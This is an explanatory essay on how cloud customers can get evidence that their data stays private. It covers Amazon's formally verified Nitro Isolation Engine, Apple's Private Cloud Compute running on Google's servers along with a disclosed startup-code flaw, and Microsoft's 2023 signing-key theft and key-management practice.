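The Nitro Hypervisor contains device drivers and a good deal of Amazon's business logic, and it was not designed for formal proof. According to Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*, the team therefore moved the part that enforces isolation into a separate component and wrote it in Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. The result is a separation kernel, John Rushby's 1981 term for a minimal component that keeps a system's compartments apart and leaves all other decisions to other software.

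The rest of the hypervisor still decides when to create a virtual machine, how much memory it gets and when it runs. But it no longer has direct access to tenants' data. It has to send the engine a request, called a hypercall, and the engine checks it before acting.

The engine isolates tenants mainly through a set of address tables (Mulligan, 2025, *Nitro Isolation Engine*). Each virtual machine has its own memory addresses, and the processor uses the tables to translate them into physical locations. If no entry in tenant B's table points to a page that belongs to tenant A, B has no address for that page. Because the engine controls these tables, a bug in the hypervisor's scheduler might starve a tenant of processor time but should not expose the tenant's memory.

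Saidi adds in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the engine controls access to the processor's registers and to input and output devices, and that it is the only component that mediates access to customer data. Tenants therefore have to trust much less code for isolation.

In December 2025, Mulligan reported about 260,000 lines of models and proofs. According to Amazon Science, they had grown to 330,000 lines by June 2026. Wilson (2026) gave the same figure in a conference talk, *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*. The line counts are a better indication of the effort than of how much of the hypervisor the proof covers, because much of the text consists of specifications, including a description of Amazon's Graviton5 processor and a statement of what each hypercall should do.

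### What the engine does with each request

The team wrote a contract for each verified operation, specifying what must be true before the operation starts and what will be true when it ends. The proof shows that the code always finishes and satisfies the contract.

One contract covers a virtual processor that tries to switch itself on, even though it must already be on to make the request. The engine must return the error "AlreadyOn" and leave everything else in the system unchanged. The second requirement makes the contract useful for security, because a tester who sent the request would see the correct error code but might not notice that the engine had also changed a value in another tenant's memory.

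A proof that the code satisfies its contracts is called a proof of functional correctness. It also establishes memory safety, which means, for example, that the program never writes past the end of the space set aside for a piece of data. Finally, it rules out run-time errors, which would stop the program. To make the proof manageable, the team used only μRust, a subset of Rust without some of the language's more advanced features.

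Functional correctness doesn't guarantee confidentiality, because the specification itself could allow a leak. If it let an error code depend on another tenant's data, code that followed it exactly would leak that data. The team therefore proved confidentiality and integrity separately from functional correctness. Mulligan defines integrity as the property that operations on one virtual machine do not affect the private state of another.

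### Noninterference

The usual mathematical definition of confidentiality is noninterference. It requires that if any two states of a system look the same to an observer, and the system takes the same step from each, the resulting states also look the same to that observer. *Formalization of security* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that researchers can express many security policies for whole systems in this form.

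Write s ~ t to mean that states s and t look the same to the observer, and step(s) for the state that follows s. The condition is then

if s ~ t, then step(s) ~ step(t).

If this holds for every kind of step, it also holds for any sequence of steps, because each step starts from the result of the previous one. The team therefore only has to check each kind of step once.

Suppose tenants A and B are rival builders who rent virtual machines on the same server, and A is preparing a bid for a contract. Two runs of the server are identical except that A's bid is $4 million in the first and $6 million in the second. The bid is in A's memory, which B can't see, so the two runs look the same to B.

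A now shuts down its virtual machine, and the hypervisor gives the same page of memory to B. If the engine handed over the page without erasing it, B would find 4 in the first run and 6 in the second. The runs would no longer look the same, so the condition would fail for this step and the team could not complete the proof. If the engine erases the page first, B finds zeros in both runs and learns nothing about the bid.

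Amazon Science gives as an example the guarantee that the engine always erases a virtual machine's memory before reusing it. The theorem covers every reuse of memory that goes through the verified code, whereas an auditor checks only a sample of server handovers. The theorem does not cover local drives or a GPU's own memory, which a provider also has to clear.

Noninterference also rules out leaks that don't involve copying the secret. Amazon Science describes a machine with one private and one public register, running a program that checks the private value to determine whether to set the public register to 1. The program never copies the private value, but an observer who sees the public register can infer it.

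A virtual machine that released no information would be useless. If A emails its bid to the client, the network traffic will differ between the two runs, as A intended. The theorem therefore allows for information that a virtual machine is permitted to release. A careless list of permitted releases could allow almost anything and leave the theorem true but nearly worthless. In the abstract of a 2026 conference talk on the proof, Chong, Dockins and colleagues say they used an "expansive definition" of the observer, and it is better to err in that direction. But someone outside Amazon would need to read the definition and the list to judge how strong the theorem is.

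Mulligan describes the engine as separating tenants from each other and from the rest of the hypervisor, which runs above it. An observer who controlled the rest of the hypervisor, such as an employee, should therefore also be unable to read a tenant's memory through the verified hypercalls.

The team proved noninterference for a simplified description of the engine, in which each hypercall happens in one indivisible step. A further proof connects this description to the detailed contracts, which are connected to the code. A Graviton5, however, has 192 cores, and several of them may make requests at the same moment. The engine uses locks to make one core wait while another changes shared data. The team verified these locks with other tools, including Verus, which automatically checks Rust code against a specification. *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* (Parno, 2026) reports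 that Amazon used Verus on key components of the engine.

### Parts of the engine without a proof

In their abstract, Chong and colleagues write that the proof covers the core hypercalls for managing virtual machines, power management, various utility hypercalls and part of the code for handling failed instructions and memory accesses. It does not yet cover the code that manages PCI devices, such as cards plugged into the server, or the code that passes interrupts (signals that something needs attention) to virtual machines. This scope is narrower than their statement in the same abstract that the system "behaves as specified for all operations". Saidi likewise says the verification covers only the hypercalls that start, run and shut down a virtual machine.

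A flaw in a part the proof doesn't cover could break isolation without contradicting the theorem. Amazon acknowledges this and plans to extend the proof. For now, it relies on testing for those parts, as every other hypervisor maker does.

The proof also assumes that the Rust compiler and the hardware work correctly. A bug in the compiler, which translates the source code into processor instructions, could introduce a flaw that is not in the source. The processor could also behave differently from the team's description of it. The team tests whether its specifications match reality, partly by turning them into programs it can run, but these tests can miss rare discrepancies. Saidi points out that all verified software depends on assumptions of this kind, and refers readers to Amazon's white paper on the engine for details.

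### Timing leaks

The two-run comparison above does not include how long operations take. If an operation took two microseconds when A's bid was $4 million and three when it was $6 million, B might tell the runs apart by timing it. A noninterference theorem rules this out only if its model includes time. The announcements by Saidi and Mulligan do not claim that Amazon's model includes it, and a model in which each hypercall is a single indivisible step probably does not.

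Amazon deals with timing differently. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, part of an older white paper on Nitro's design, gives the example of a program that checks a password one character at a time and stops at the first mistake. A guess with the right first character takes slightly longer to fail, so an attacker can find the password character by character.

To prevent such attacks between tenants, AWS never lets two customers use the same processor core at the same time, so they never share at once the fast caches inside each core, which most known attacks have exploited. Some cheaper instances (AWS's word for rented virtual machines) can take turns on a core, and the hypervisor clears the core's internal state between turns.

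This is a good design that probably stops most of the published attacks on processors, but the case for it is an engineering argument rather than a formal proof. Some instance sizes are a stated exception because they can share part of the last-level cache, a larger store that serves many cores. Song and colleagues' attack on GPU servers also worked through a shared memory controller rather than a shared core. AWS lets customers see how their instance's cores and caches are arranged, so they can choose a size that shares no cache. They can also pay more to have a physical server to themselves.

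### No GPU instance yet

The engine became available on June 10, 2026, on M9g and M9gd instances, which are general-purpose machines with Graviton5 processors and no GPUs. Saidi says the engine runs on all Graviton5 instances. In its launch announcements, Amazon names no GPU instance that uses it.

A customer could easily get a different impression from AWS's general Nitro product page, which describes the engine as a component of the Nitro System that "proves" isolation "with mathematical assurances" and doesn't mention Graviton5. In 2024 AWS was presenting the Nitro System as a whole as the center of its security strategy for AI, including the protection of model weights (AWSInsider, 2024). Wilson says that the system's ban on access by Amazon's staff extends to AI accelerators "by design". A customer with weights on an AWS GPU therefore has the older claim about the system's design, but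 not the new proof.

Installing the engine on GPU instances would not fully extend the proof to them, because GPUs are PCI devices and the proof doesn't yet cover device management. Devices can often read a server's main memory directly, so the software has to restrict which parts each device can reach. A mistake in those restrictions could let one tenant's GPU read another tenant's data even if every verified hypercall worked correctly.

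The theorem would also be of little use to the leading AI labs, which insist on bare metal and so have no hypervisor to verify. It also would not have prevented most of the failures that SemiAnalysis found in 2026, because those came from badly configured networks and control planes, which a proof about a hypervisor does not cover.

However, AI companies also use ordinary processors, on which AI agents often run programs and other tools. Amazon (2025) says that Meta has agreed to deploy tens of millions of Graviton cores for agents. The proof could be valuable to a company that runs AI-written code next to other tenants' work, even if no GPU is involved.

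### Access to the code and the proofs

A machine-checked proof could be the easiest security evidence for outsiders to verify, though they would need the proof files. According to Amazon Science, Isabelle checked the earlier version, which had about a quarter of a million lines, in half an hour on an ordinary laptop. Repeating an audit takes more effort than that.

In December 2025 Amazon promised to "engage with customers" to give them access to the engine's code and proofs. In June 2026 Saidi wrote that Amazon planned to make both available to third parties for inspection. Neither statement includes a date or a promise of public release. Amazon has published AutoCorrode, the general-purpose tools it built for the project, and PLDI, a programming languages conference, offered a 2026 tutorial in which participants worked on examples from the engine. Specialists can use these to judge the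 method, but not to check whether the complete theorem matches Amazon's description of it.

A customer who had all the files could rerun the proof in half an hour, but an expert could need months to read the specifications closely enough to find a missing case. The customer would also need evidence that the server they rent runs a compiled copy of the verified code. Remote attestation could provide this if the hardware signed a hash of the engine and outsiders could reproduce that hash from the source. Saidi's announcement doesn't offer this, so for now customers have to trust Amazon that their servers run the verified code.

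### NCC Group's review of the design

Unlike the proof, NCC Group's 2022 review of Nitro's design was done by outsiders and proved nothing about the code.

NCC Group reviewed Nitro's administrative interfaces and how Amazon builds and deploys the software. AWS lists the claims NCC Group checked, including that staff have no way to access encrypted data sent over the network, that every use of an administrative interface requires authorization and is logged, and that servers run only tested and signed software.

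NCC Group found no gaps in the design that would undermine these claims. It observed that every design involves trade-offs, and that Amazon had chosen a design in which a malicious compromise would have effects similar to those of a minor hardware fault. Wilson tells customers that the review "affirmed all Nitro System security claims", which is too broad, because a design review could have missed a flaw in the code.

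The proof covers one particular version of the engine's source code, so it can't show that an employee is unable to install a different version, such as one that copies every tenant's memory to a disk. NCC Group's review is still important because it examined the procedures that are supposed to prevent this. But the review finished more than three years before Amazon released the engine, so a customer who relies on both has to assume that the procedures haven't become weaker.

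### seL4 and SeKVM

Amazon's proof follows earlier academic work. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel written in C. Its developers also used Isabelle to prove that the code meets a more abstract specification. That proof was about a quarter of a million lines long when they announced it and has grown considerably since. The seL4 project also proved security properties of the kernel in Isabelle, and *Formalization of security* places those proofs among the ones about how information flows through real systems.

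seL4's record is some of the best evidence that this approach works outside mathematics. According to Amazon Science, its developers have observed no bugs in the verified parts of the code. They still test the unverified parts and the assumptions they can't express formally.

SeKVM, which Columbia Engineering presented in 2021 as the first formally verified system for cloud computing, came closer to Amazon's problem. It is a version of KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, so its developers had to work with a large existing program, whereas Amazon's team could design the engine for verification from the start. *Formalization of security* also describes a proof of confidentiality and integrity for a model of KVM that accounts for the fact that, on modern processors, one core may see another core's changes to memory out of order.

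Saidi calls Nitro "the first formally verified cloud hypervisor", which is hard to reconcile with Columbia's announcement five years earlier. Amazon Science more carefully describes it as the first to be deployed in a commercial cloud. That deployment is an achievement because Amazon has to update the proof whenever it changes the verified code. Mulligan names seL4 and SeKVM among the projects that inspired the work.

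### A formal model of AMD's encrypted virtual machines

With the Nitro Isolation Engine, tenants rely on software that the provider wrote. AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), which underlies its confidential virtual machines, is meant to protect tenants even if the provider's hypervisor is hostile. *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (Weerasena, Das and Mishra, 2026) describes a mathematical model of SEV that was checked for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Das works at AMD, and Weerasena and Mishra are at the University of Florida.

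Their definition of confidentiality also compares two runs. Two virtual machines start in equivalent states and then do different computations, and a hostile hypervisor must be unable to tell them apart. For integrity, the hypervisor is what behaves differently in the two runs, and the virtual machine, given the same inputs, must end up with the same results. They acknowledge that no such system can guarantee that a virtual machine runs at all, because the hypervisor can refuse to schedule it.

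Weerasena and colleagues modeled AMD's specification, whereas Amazon's team verified source code that runs on its servers. A chip or its firmware can depart from the specification, and an attacker can do things the model leaves out. For example, a proof about hypervisor commands would not have prevented the TEE.fail attack, which recorded traffic on the memory bus. The model also assumes the cloud provider set up the machine correctly before any tenant arrived.

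The most important omission for GPU customers is SEV-TIO, the extension that protects data passing between a confidential virtual machine and its devices. Amazon's proof doesn't yet cover device management either, so neither project has verified the connection between the virtual machine and a GPU.

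## Apple's Private Cloud Compute on Google's servers

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for a phone. Apple designed it to let customers' devices check the servers' software themselves, whereas Amazon's customers have to take Amazon's word that their servers run the verified engine. The phone sends data only to a server whose software appears in a public log, and Apple publishes the software so that outsiders can look for flaws in it.

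PCC ran only on Apple's own servers until June 2026, when Apple announced that PCC would also run on Google's. As Google's tenant, Apple has many of the same worries as any company that rents GPUs.

### Five requirements

The announcement, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, keeps the five requirements Apple already had for the system. Apple's main technical document on PCC, the Security Guide, gained short explanations of several of them in July, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), which tracks edits to the guide. In plain words, the requirements are:

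- Stateless computation: a server uses a person's data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards.
- Enforceable guarantees: the technology itself has to enforce the protections, because a company policy is not enough.
- No privileged runtime access: administrators have no special way into a running server that might expose users' data.
- Non-targetability: an attacker can't single out one user without trying to compromise the whole system.
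- Verifiable transparency: outside researchers can check Apple's privacy and security claims.

Statelessness is especially hard to check from outside. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) found in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* that PCC's answers did not depend on earlier requests. A server that keeps nothing would produce this result, but so would one that stores every request and never uses it in an answer.

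### How a phone sends a request

Dittmar and colleagues reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices to see how it handles requests such as summarizing an email. The software selects in the background whether to process a request on the phone or send it to PCC. It doesn't show the user which option it selected, and no setting restricts it to the models on the phone.

PCC is free, so Apple has to limit its use, ideally without learning who sends each request. The phone first identifies itself to Apple and receives a long-lived token with a blind signature, which means Apple signs the token without seeing it. Apple can later recognize the token as valid but can't tell whose it is. The phone then exchanges this token for a batch of one-time tokens.

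Next, the phone checks measurements of the server's software, which the server's hardware has signed. It confirms that the signature is valid and that the log contains those measurements. The phone releases the key that decrypts the request only if both checks pass.

The phone encrypts the email, attaches a one-time token and sends both through a relay that another company runs. The relay receives the phone's internet address but can't read the email. Apple's gateway checks the token without receiving the address. The server decrypts the email, returns a summary and is supposed to delete everything. No cryptographic protocol can force a server to delete data it has decrypted, so deletion depends on the server's software.

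The phones followed this protocol, but the live servers departed from Apple's documents in several ways. The servers accepted a long-lived token after the team blanked out its signature, although the published source code contains a check of that signature. They accepted the same one-time token between two and five times. They also accepted a pair of tokens from two different devices, although the documentation said the servers verify that the tokens match.

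These checks mainly protect Apple against people who overuse the service. An attacker would still have needed a valid one-time token, and skipping the checks did not expose anyone's email. But anyone who relied on the published code would have been wrong about what the servers did. Apple thanked the researchers and clarified its documentation without changing the checks.

### From source code to running software

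Apple publishes source code for only some of PCC's security-critical components. Even for those, outsiders can't confirm that the code matches the software on the servers, because Apple does not offer reproducible builds, which let anyone compile the source into exactly the same file, with the same hash. Researchers instead have to study the compiled files (binaries), which are much harder to read and from which Apple has removed function names.

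*Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a method for providers that want to keep their source code private. A build program that outsiders can inspect runs on attested hardware. The program hashes the private source code, compiles it and measures the resulting build. The hardware then signs a statement that source code with that hash produced a build with that measurement.

An auditor could read the source code under a confidentiality agreement and publish its hash. Customers could then check that their server runs the build made from that source. This might suit a GPU cloud that treats its host software as a trade secret, though customers would still have to trust the auditor's reading of the code.

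### A log that nobody can quietly edit

PCC's transparency log is append-only, so Apple can add entries but can't remove or change old ones without detection. Logs of this kind use a hash tree.

Suppose a log has eight entries, A to H, one for each software release. The operator hashes each entry, then hashes the eight results in pairs to get four, those four in pairs to get two, and the last two together to get a single hash, the root. The operator signs and publishes the root. Changing any entry would change the root.

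To prove to a phone that release C is in the log, the operator sends three hashes: one for D, one covering A and B, and one covering E to H. The phone hashes C itself and combines the result with each of the three in turn. If the final hash matches the signed root, C is in the log, and the phone has confirmed this without downloading the log. Doubling the log's size adds one hash to the proof, so a log with a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or about 640 bytes with SHA-256.

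The tree also makes it easy to check that the log has only grown. If the operator adds four more entries to the first eight, then

new root = hash(old root, hash covering the four new entries).

Anyone who saved the old root needs one more hash to confirm that the first eight entries are unchanged, though logs of other sizes can take a few more. The operator could still cheat by keeping two logs, one for researchers and one for a particular victim's phone, so people also have to compare the roots they receive.

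If a government forced Apple to run a compromised build, as in the Trusted Computing Group's example, phones would reject the build unless it had a public log entry. Researchers would then see a release that Apple hadn't explained and could ask what it contained. They might have to wait for an answer, because Apple may delay publishing some binaries by up to 90 days in certain circumstances.

### A bad build in plain sight

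The log doesn't show whether a release is good or bad. Husain and Nguyen (2026) demonstrated this in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* with a simulation on their own computers. They studied Apple Reference Image, a feature that certifies that a photograph came from a real iPhone camera. To do this, PCC has to process the raw photograph unencrypted.

Husain and Nguyen wrote two versions of a server that processes photographs. One kept nothing, while the other secretly saved a gradient, the information a training step uses to adjust a model. They put both versions in a log and sent each 27 photographs. The client accepted both, and the returned pictures were identical to the last byte. When Husain and Nguyen removed the second version from the log, the client rejected it, so the check was working.

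The saved gradient contained enough information to reconstruct a small version of the photograph. It held each pixel's value multiplied by the same factor, along with the factor itself. If a pixel's value was 0.8 and the factor was 0.5, the server saved 0.4 and 0.5, and dividing 0.4 by 0.5 gives 0.8. The reconstructed images matched the originals almost perfectly. Each was 64 by 64 pixels and took up about 48 kilobytes.

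The experiment used a simple network that makes this kind of recovery easy, and Husain and Nguyen stress that they have no evidence that Apple trains on users' photographs. The simulated client also had no help from researchers. In practice, someone who studied the second version's binary might well notice that it writes a file for every photograph. The log therefore protects users only to the extent that competent people examine what it lists.

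### What changed on Google's servers

Apple built its newest models using the technology behind Google's Gemini, and the most demanding of them run on NVIDIA GPUs in Google's data centers. Apple still runs its own servers alongside them. Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect quoted in InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026), called the design "the engineering solution to a business dependency problem". His description may well explain why Apple went to Google, but it isn't evidence of whether the design works.

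The servers combine Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode and Google's Titan chip. According to Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google*, Titan is a root of trust that sits between the memory that holds a server's startup code and the components that load it.

Apple doesn't rely on confidential computing alone to protect data from the host's software, partly because of side channels. It counts every component, from the firmware and the host's operating system to the application, as part of the trusted computing base, and says its transparency requirement applies to all of them. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Apple and Google engineered an open-source host stack for this purpose. Most GPU cloud tenants can't inspect the host's software to a comparable degree.

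Apple requires attestation from at least two roots of trust, from independent vendors, for any component that could be used to extract users' data. An attacker with a stolen Intel key, such as the one recovered in TEE.fail, should therefore still have to defeat a second vendor's evidence.

Google is a harder case because it makes Titan and has physical access to the Intel processors. If those were the two roots of trust for a component, Google alone might be able to satisfy both. The announcement doesn't say which vendors cover which components.

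Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in PCC. It serves the same purpose as the lists of approved machines that others have proposed in response to physical attacks. But the ledger alone can't reveal whether someone has tampered with a machine since Apple added it.

Other parts of the design limit what an intruder could do. A separate process handles the first reading of data from the network, where a malicious request would do its damage. An intruder could stay in a long-running server for weeks, but this system restarts the shared inference software after a short time, so an intruder who took it over would probably have to break in again. The attested keys are in a different confidential virtual machine that receives no outside input.

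### Promises and deliveries by December 2026

Much of the June announcement described plans. Apple wrote that PCC on Google Cloud would move gradually towards "the complete set of protections" during a summer preview, so some early users may have had fewer protections than the design includes. Apple also promised to publish all the binaries, provide research tools, give researchers access to live servers in a research mode, and update the Security Guide later in the year.

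Apple kept one promise within weeks, by giving a technical talk at the Confidential Computing Summit. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) reports that Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, presented a scale of four levels for cloud AI:

| Level | Protection |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Mostly company policy |
| 1 | Sealed, auditable servers with measured startup and tamper-resistant logs |
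| 2 | Also public transparency, anonymous access and no targeting of individuals |
| 3 | Also defenses against advanced side channels and tampering in the supply chain |

A GPU cloud whose main evidence is a SOC 2 report would probably be at level 0 of the scale. Apple created the scale, and its top level closely matches what Apple says it has built.

The Security Guide probably still did not cover the Google servers in late autumn. Apple expanded it on July 7, but the table of contents that ConductAtlas recorded then had no chapter on Google Cloud. ConductAtlas also recorded an update on August 14, which it rated low in severity. In November, Husain and Nguyen cited the guide for PCC in general but still relied on the June announcement for the Google servers. A later update may cover them, but until then outsiders have little more than a blog post and a talk explaining how the two roots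 of trust and the ledger work.

The promised binaries and research access matter more than the guide, because they would let researchers test the claims. When Converge Digest reported on the talk in late June, it still wrote that researchers "will receive" both. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla call the host stack open source but don't say how much of the host it covers.

Apple also commissions audits of PCC and publishes a quarterly SOC 3 report covering the previous 12 months. The latest report listed in July 2026 covers the period ending April 30, before the move to Google. The auditor examined how Apple prepares and verifies its servers but gave no opinion on the AI services.

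EY's *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026) describes servers with Apple's own chips. Each server must pass five checks before it gets a certificate, and issuing certificates requires staff from three separate teams. The report excludes physical security at three companies that house some of the equipment.

Some customers will want to know where a request goes and which laws apply there. In *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, a post on Apple's developer forum, a developer asked how a user could tell where PCC had processed a given request. Sandhu asked what would happen if a government made a demand of Google that it couldn't make of Apple. If the design works, Google has no readable data to hand over. But a government might instead demand access to the machines, and the design would then have to withstand an attacker who has Google's cooperation.

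### A flaw in the startup code

In October 2024 Apple released its Virtual Research Environment, which runs PCC's server software on a researcher's own Mac. In *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, the company invited anyone interested to verify its claims and offered rewards for reports of flaws. Drinor Selmanaj, the founder of the security company Sentry, used the environment to find a flaw, CVE-2026-20685, and Apple paid him $150,000.

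Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) explains how the attack works. The first program that runs on a PCC server downloads the rest of the software as archives and unpacks them into a temporary folder. It runs as root, the account with full control of the machine. The program added each archived file's name to the folder's path without checking the name.

In a path, two dots mean "go up one folder", so an archive could contain a file whose name began with several pairs of dots, and the program would write that file outside the intended folder. The flaw was in the program's general routine for archives. The program had specialized routines for Apple's own archive formats, which it recognized from the first four bytes, but the common tar format has its signature at byte 257, so tar archives went to the general routine.

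Two safeguards could have stopped the attack. The function for validating the configuration of these archives was empty in the published source code. Each archive could also have a hash, but this was optional, so an attacker who supplied the configuration could leave it out. Selmanaj used the flaw to redirect a server's telemetry, including data about its AI work, to his own machine.

Sentry emphasizes that an attacker could use the flaw to write files as root and undermine PCC's privacy guarantees. Apple describes it much more mildly in MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), saying that an attacker in a privileged position on the network may be able to "leak sensitive information", without mentioning writing files.

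Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) lists a medium severity score of 6.5 out of 10. The score is based on a serious loss of confidentiality but no effect on system integrity, which seems inconsistent with Sentry's account of writing files as root.

The effect on users is also uncertain. PCC's telemetry normally lets only approved fields leave a server. *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* (Belfiore, 2026) refers to data connected with AI requests, which does not necessarily mean the text of the requests. Selmanaj worked in the research environment, not on Apple's live servers, and Exploit Intel's entry lists no known use of the flaw by attackers. Still, the size of the $150,000 payment suggests that the flaw was important.

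### Two ways to read the case

Supporters of publication can point out that it let an outsider with no access to Apple's data centers find a serious flaw in the startup code. Most cloud companies keep such code secret, so a tenant at an ordinary GPU cloud could not have read it. The public record of the flaw and its fix appeared in May 2026, and Sentry explained the details in July.

A skeptic can reply that every check passed despite the flaw. The log listed the flawed releases, the hardware measured them correctly, and a phone following the protocol would have sent its data to a server running them. MITRE's record lists all releases before the fix as affected. If that is literally true, outside researchers could have inspected the flawed code for about a year and a half after Apple released its research tools. An empty validation function is not especially hard to spot, so perhaps few people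 had read that code closely.

Both readings are correct, and they concern different claims. The case is good evidence that Apple's publications are detailed enough for an outsider to find a real flaw, but poor evidence of how many flaws remain, because that depends on how many skilled people have looked and for how long. A provider could tell customers more by also reporting how much outside review each release has received.

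### Google's tools and its own private service

Other companies can now copy parts of this design. Google Cloud offers open-source kits that let a customer's app check a server's attestation and then send it encrypted prompts that only that server can read. InfoQ reports that the certificate company DigiCert provides attestation that doesn't depend on Google's verification. A company that uses these tools still has to arrange its own public log and outside review to offer the rest of what Apple promises.

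Google also runs a counterpart to PCC, called Private AI Compute, on its TPUs. In a technical brief, Google states that only attested software can run on the trusted servers, that administrators have no access, and that the servers resist physical theft of data. Because a single request can involve several servers, they check one another's attestation before exchanging data. PCC's servers do the same on behalf of the user's phone.

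These are Google's statements about its own design. With PCC on Google Cloud, by contrast, Apple decides which software its devices will accept, so Google can't change that software without Apple's approval.

In September 2026, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a persistent memory for Private AI Compute. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*, reports that the memory is meant to give assistants continuity across a person's devices. A service with a memory can't be stateless in Apple's original sense. Apple is moving in a similar direction, since its July guide lists an agent that keeps limited information between requests.

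Deleting data after each request protects it even from someone who later steals a key. Stored memories lack this protection, and their privacy depends on who can obtain the keys that decrypt them.

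## Key management and the stolen Microsoft signing key of 2023

Encryption protects data only while the decryption keys stay secret, and a provider that loses control of a key may not notice. In May and June 2023, intruders read the email of senior US officials using a Microsoft signing key. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a US panel of officials and private experts, is an unusually detailed public account of how a large cloud provider managed and lost a key.

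### A key from 2016

When someone logs in to a Microsoft service, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a short file that identifies the user. The system signs the token with a private key, and the mail server admits anyone who presents a token with a valid signature. Anyone who has the private key can therefore forge a token for someone else's account and get in without a password.

The intruders had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 and used it to get into 503 personal accounts and mailboxes at 22 organizations. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558, and the Board links it to the Chinese government. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. The intruders downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

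Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. Its system for business customers replaced signing keys automatically, but in the older system for consumers, staff replaced them by hand, and not often. They stopped in 2021 after a major outage linked to a manual replacement. Microsoft had no alert to warn staff about ageing active keys, so a seven-year-old key still worked in 2023.

The stolen key was a consumer key and should not have given access to business or government mail. But Microsoft had started to publish both kinds of key in one list, and the mail system's developers wrongly assumed that a shared software library checked which kind had signed a token. The Board concluded that without this second mistake, the intrusion would not have reached the mail of the State Department or any other organization.

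The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion. On June 15 its security staff noticed unusual access to its mail systems, and the next day they received several warnings from an alert they had written and nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". The alert used a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a more expensive license. The Commerce Department did not have that license. Microsoft enabled the log for it after the intrusion but could not supply entries for the relevant weeks.

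Microsoft first assumed that the intruders had stolen login details or compromised someone's device, and took ten days to realize that they were forging tokens. After Microsoft revoked the key, its own systems no longer signed with it, so any new signature made with the key had to come from the intruders. This helped Microsoft work out which accounts they had reached.

### What Microsoft could not explain

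Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft, ranging from an insider who took the key during its creation to a quantum computer that could break the cryptography. In September 2023 it published an apparent explanation in *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023). According to that report, the signing system crashed in April 2021, and a copy of its memory, with the key in it, ended up on the corporate network. The intruders had probably taken the key from there through an engineer's account. Microsoft had no logs of the theft because it had not kept them long enough.

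Microsoft then realized that it had never found a memory copy containing the key. It told the Board in November 2023 that its account was inaccurate, but didn't correct it publicly until March 2024. Its leading hypothesis was still that the key had leaked through some operational error. The Board pointed out that Microsoft couldn't know whether it had fixed the weakness without knowing how it lost the key.

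According to TechTarget, Microsoft said in September 2024 that it now generates, stores and automatically replaces its signing keys in hardware security modules, which use keys without revealing them. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) adds that the consumer signing service has moved to confidential virtual machines. By November 2025, Microsoft had also moved about 95% of the machines that sign for business accounts and narrowed what its sensitive keys can give access to.

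These measures are sensible, but Microsoft describes them as defenses against the routes it "suspects" the intruders used, so they could fail to block the one the intruders actually used. Microsoft also supplied the figures. The Board recommended that the US cybersecurity agency check major providers' practices every year and publish the results, which would give customers a second source.

### Evidence for each stage of a key's life

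Guarding a key well doesn't help if someone copied it when it was created. The best evidence about a key's creation comes from hardware security modules, some of which can sign a statement that they generated the key internally and will not export it. A customer can check this signature much as it would check a GPU's attestation report. If someone generated the key on an ordinary computer, the customer has to trust the people who had access to that computer. The usual evidence about storage is a certificate for the device that holds the key.

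Logs provide evidence of how a key was used. The Board recommends that providers log all access to their most powerful keys, analyze the logs continuously, and keep them for as long as the key is active plus at least two years. Microsoft now aims to keep security logs for at least two years. Two years alone would have been too short for the 2016 key, because logs from April 2021, when Microsoft initially believed the key had leaked, could have expired in April 2023, two months before anyone noticed the intrusion. Two years is much more reasonable if a provider replaces its keys every month.

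A provider can also watch for use of a copied signing key. Where possible, Google records each token it issues in a database, so it can reject a validly signed token that isn't there. Such a token is also a sign that someone else may have the key. Some providers put proprietary data in their tokens to help detect forgeries, because a forger may not know to include it.

Rotation, the regular replacement of keys, is the stage that outsiders can check most easily, at least for signing keys. The provider publishes the matching public keys so that other software can verify tokens. Anyone who saves that list every month can see when a new key appears and whether the old one is removed. This costs almost nothing and doesn't require an auditor, but it can't show whether every service has stopped accepting the old key. Formal audits may not check this either, because the Board found that US government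 compliance rules did not consistently require sound key management.

Encryption keys are harder to check than signing keys because the provider has no reason to publish anything about them. Replacing them also achieves less, because an old encryption key still decrypts every copy of the data encrypted with it, whereas a stolen signing key becomes useless once every service rejects it. For example, if a thief copies a model's encrypted weights in January and the owner re-encrypts them with a new key in March, the thief can still read the January copy after obtaining the old key in June.

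At the end of a key's life, the device holding it can log that it has erased the key, or an auditor can watch someone destroy the device. Either is evidence that one copy of the key is gone.

### What a FIPS 140-3 certificate covers

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that holds keys and uses them to encrypt or sign. According to NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025), the manufacturer has an accredited laboratory test the module against the standard. A joint US and Canadian authority then reviews the report and issues the certificate. The standard has four levels to suit places as different as a guarded building and a completely unprotected location. According to NIST, it covers physical security, self-tests, key handling, and user roles and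 authentication, among other areas.

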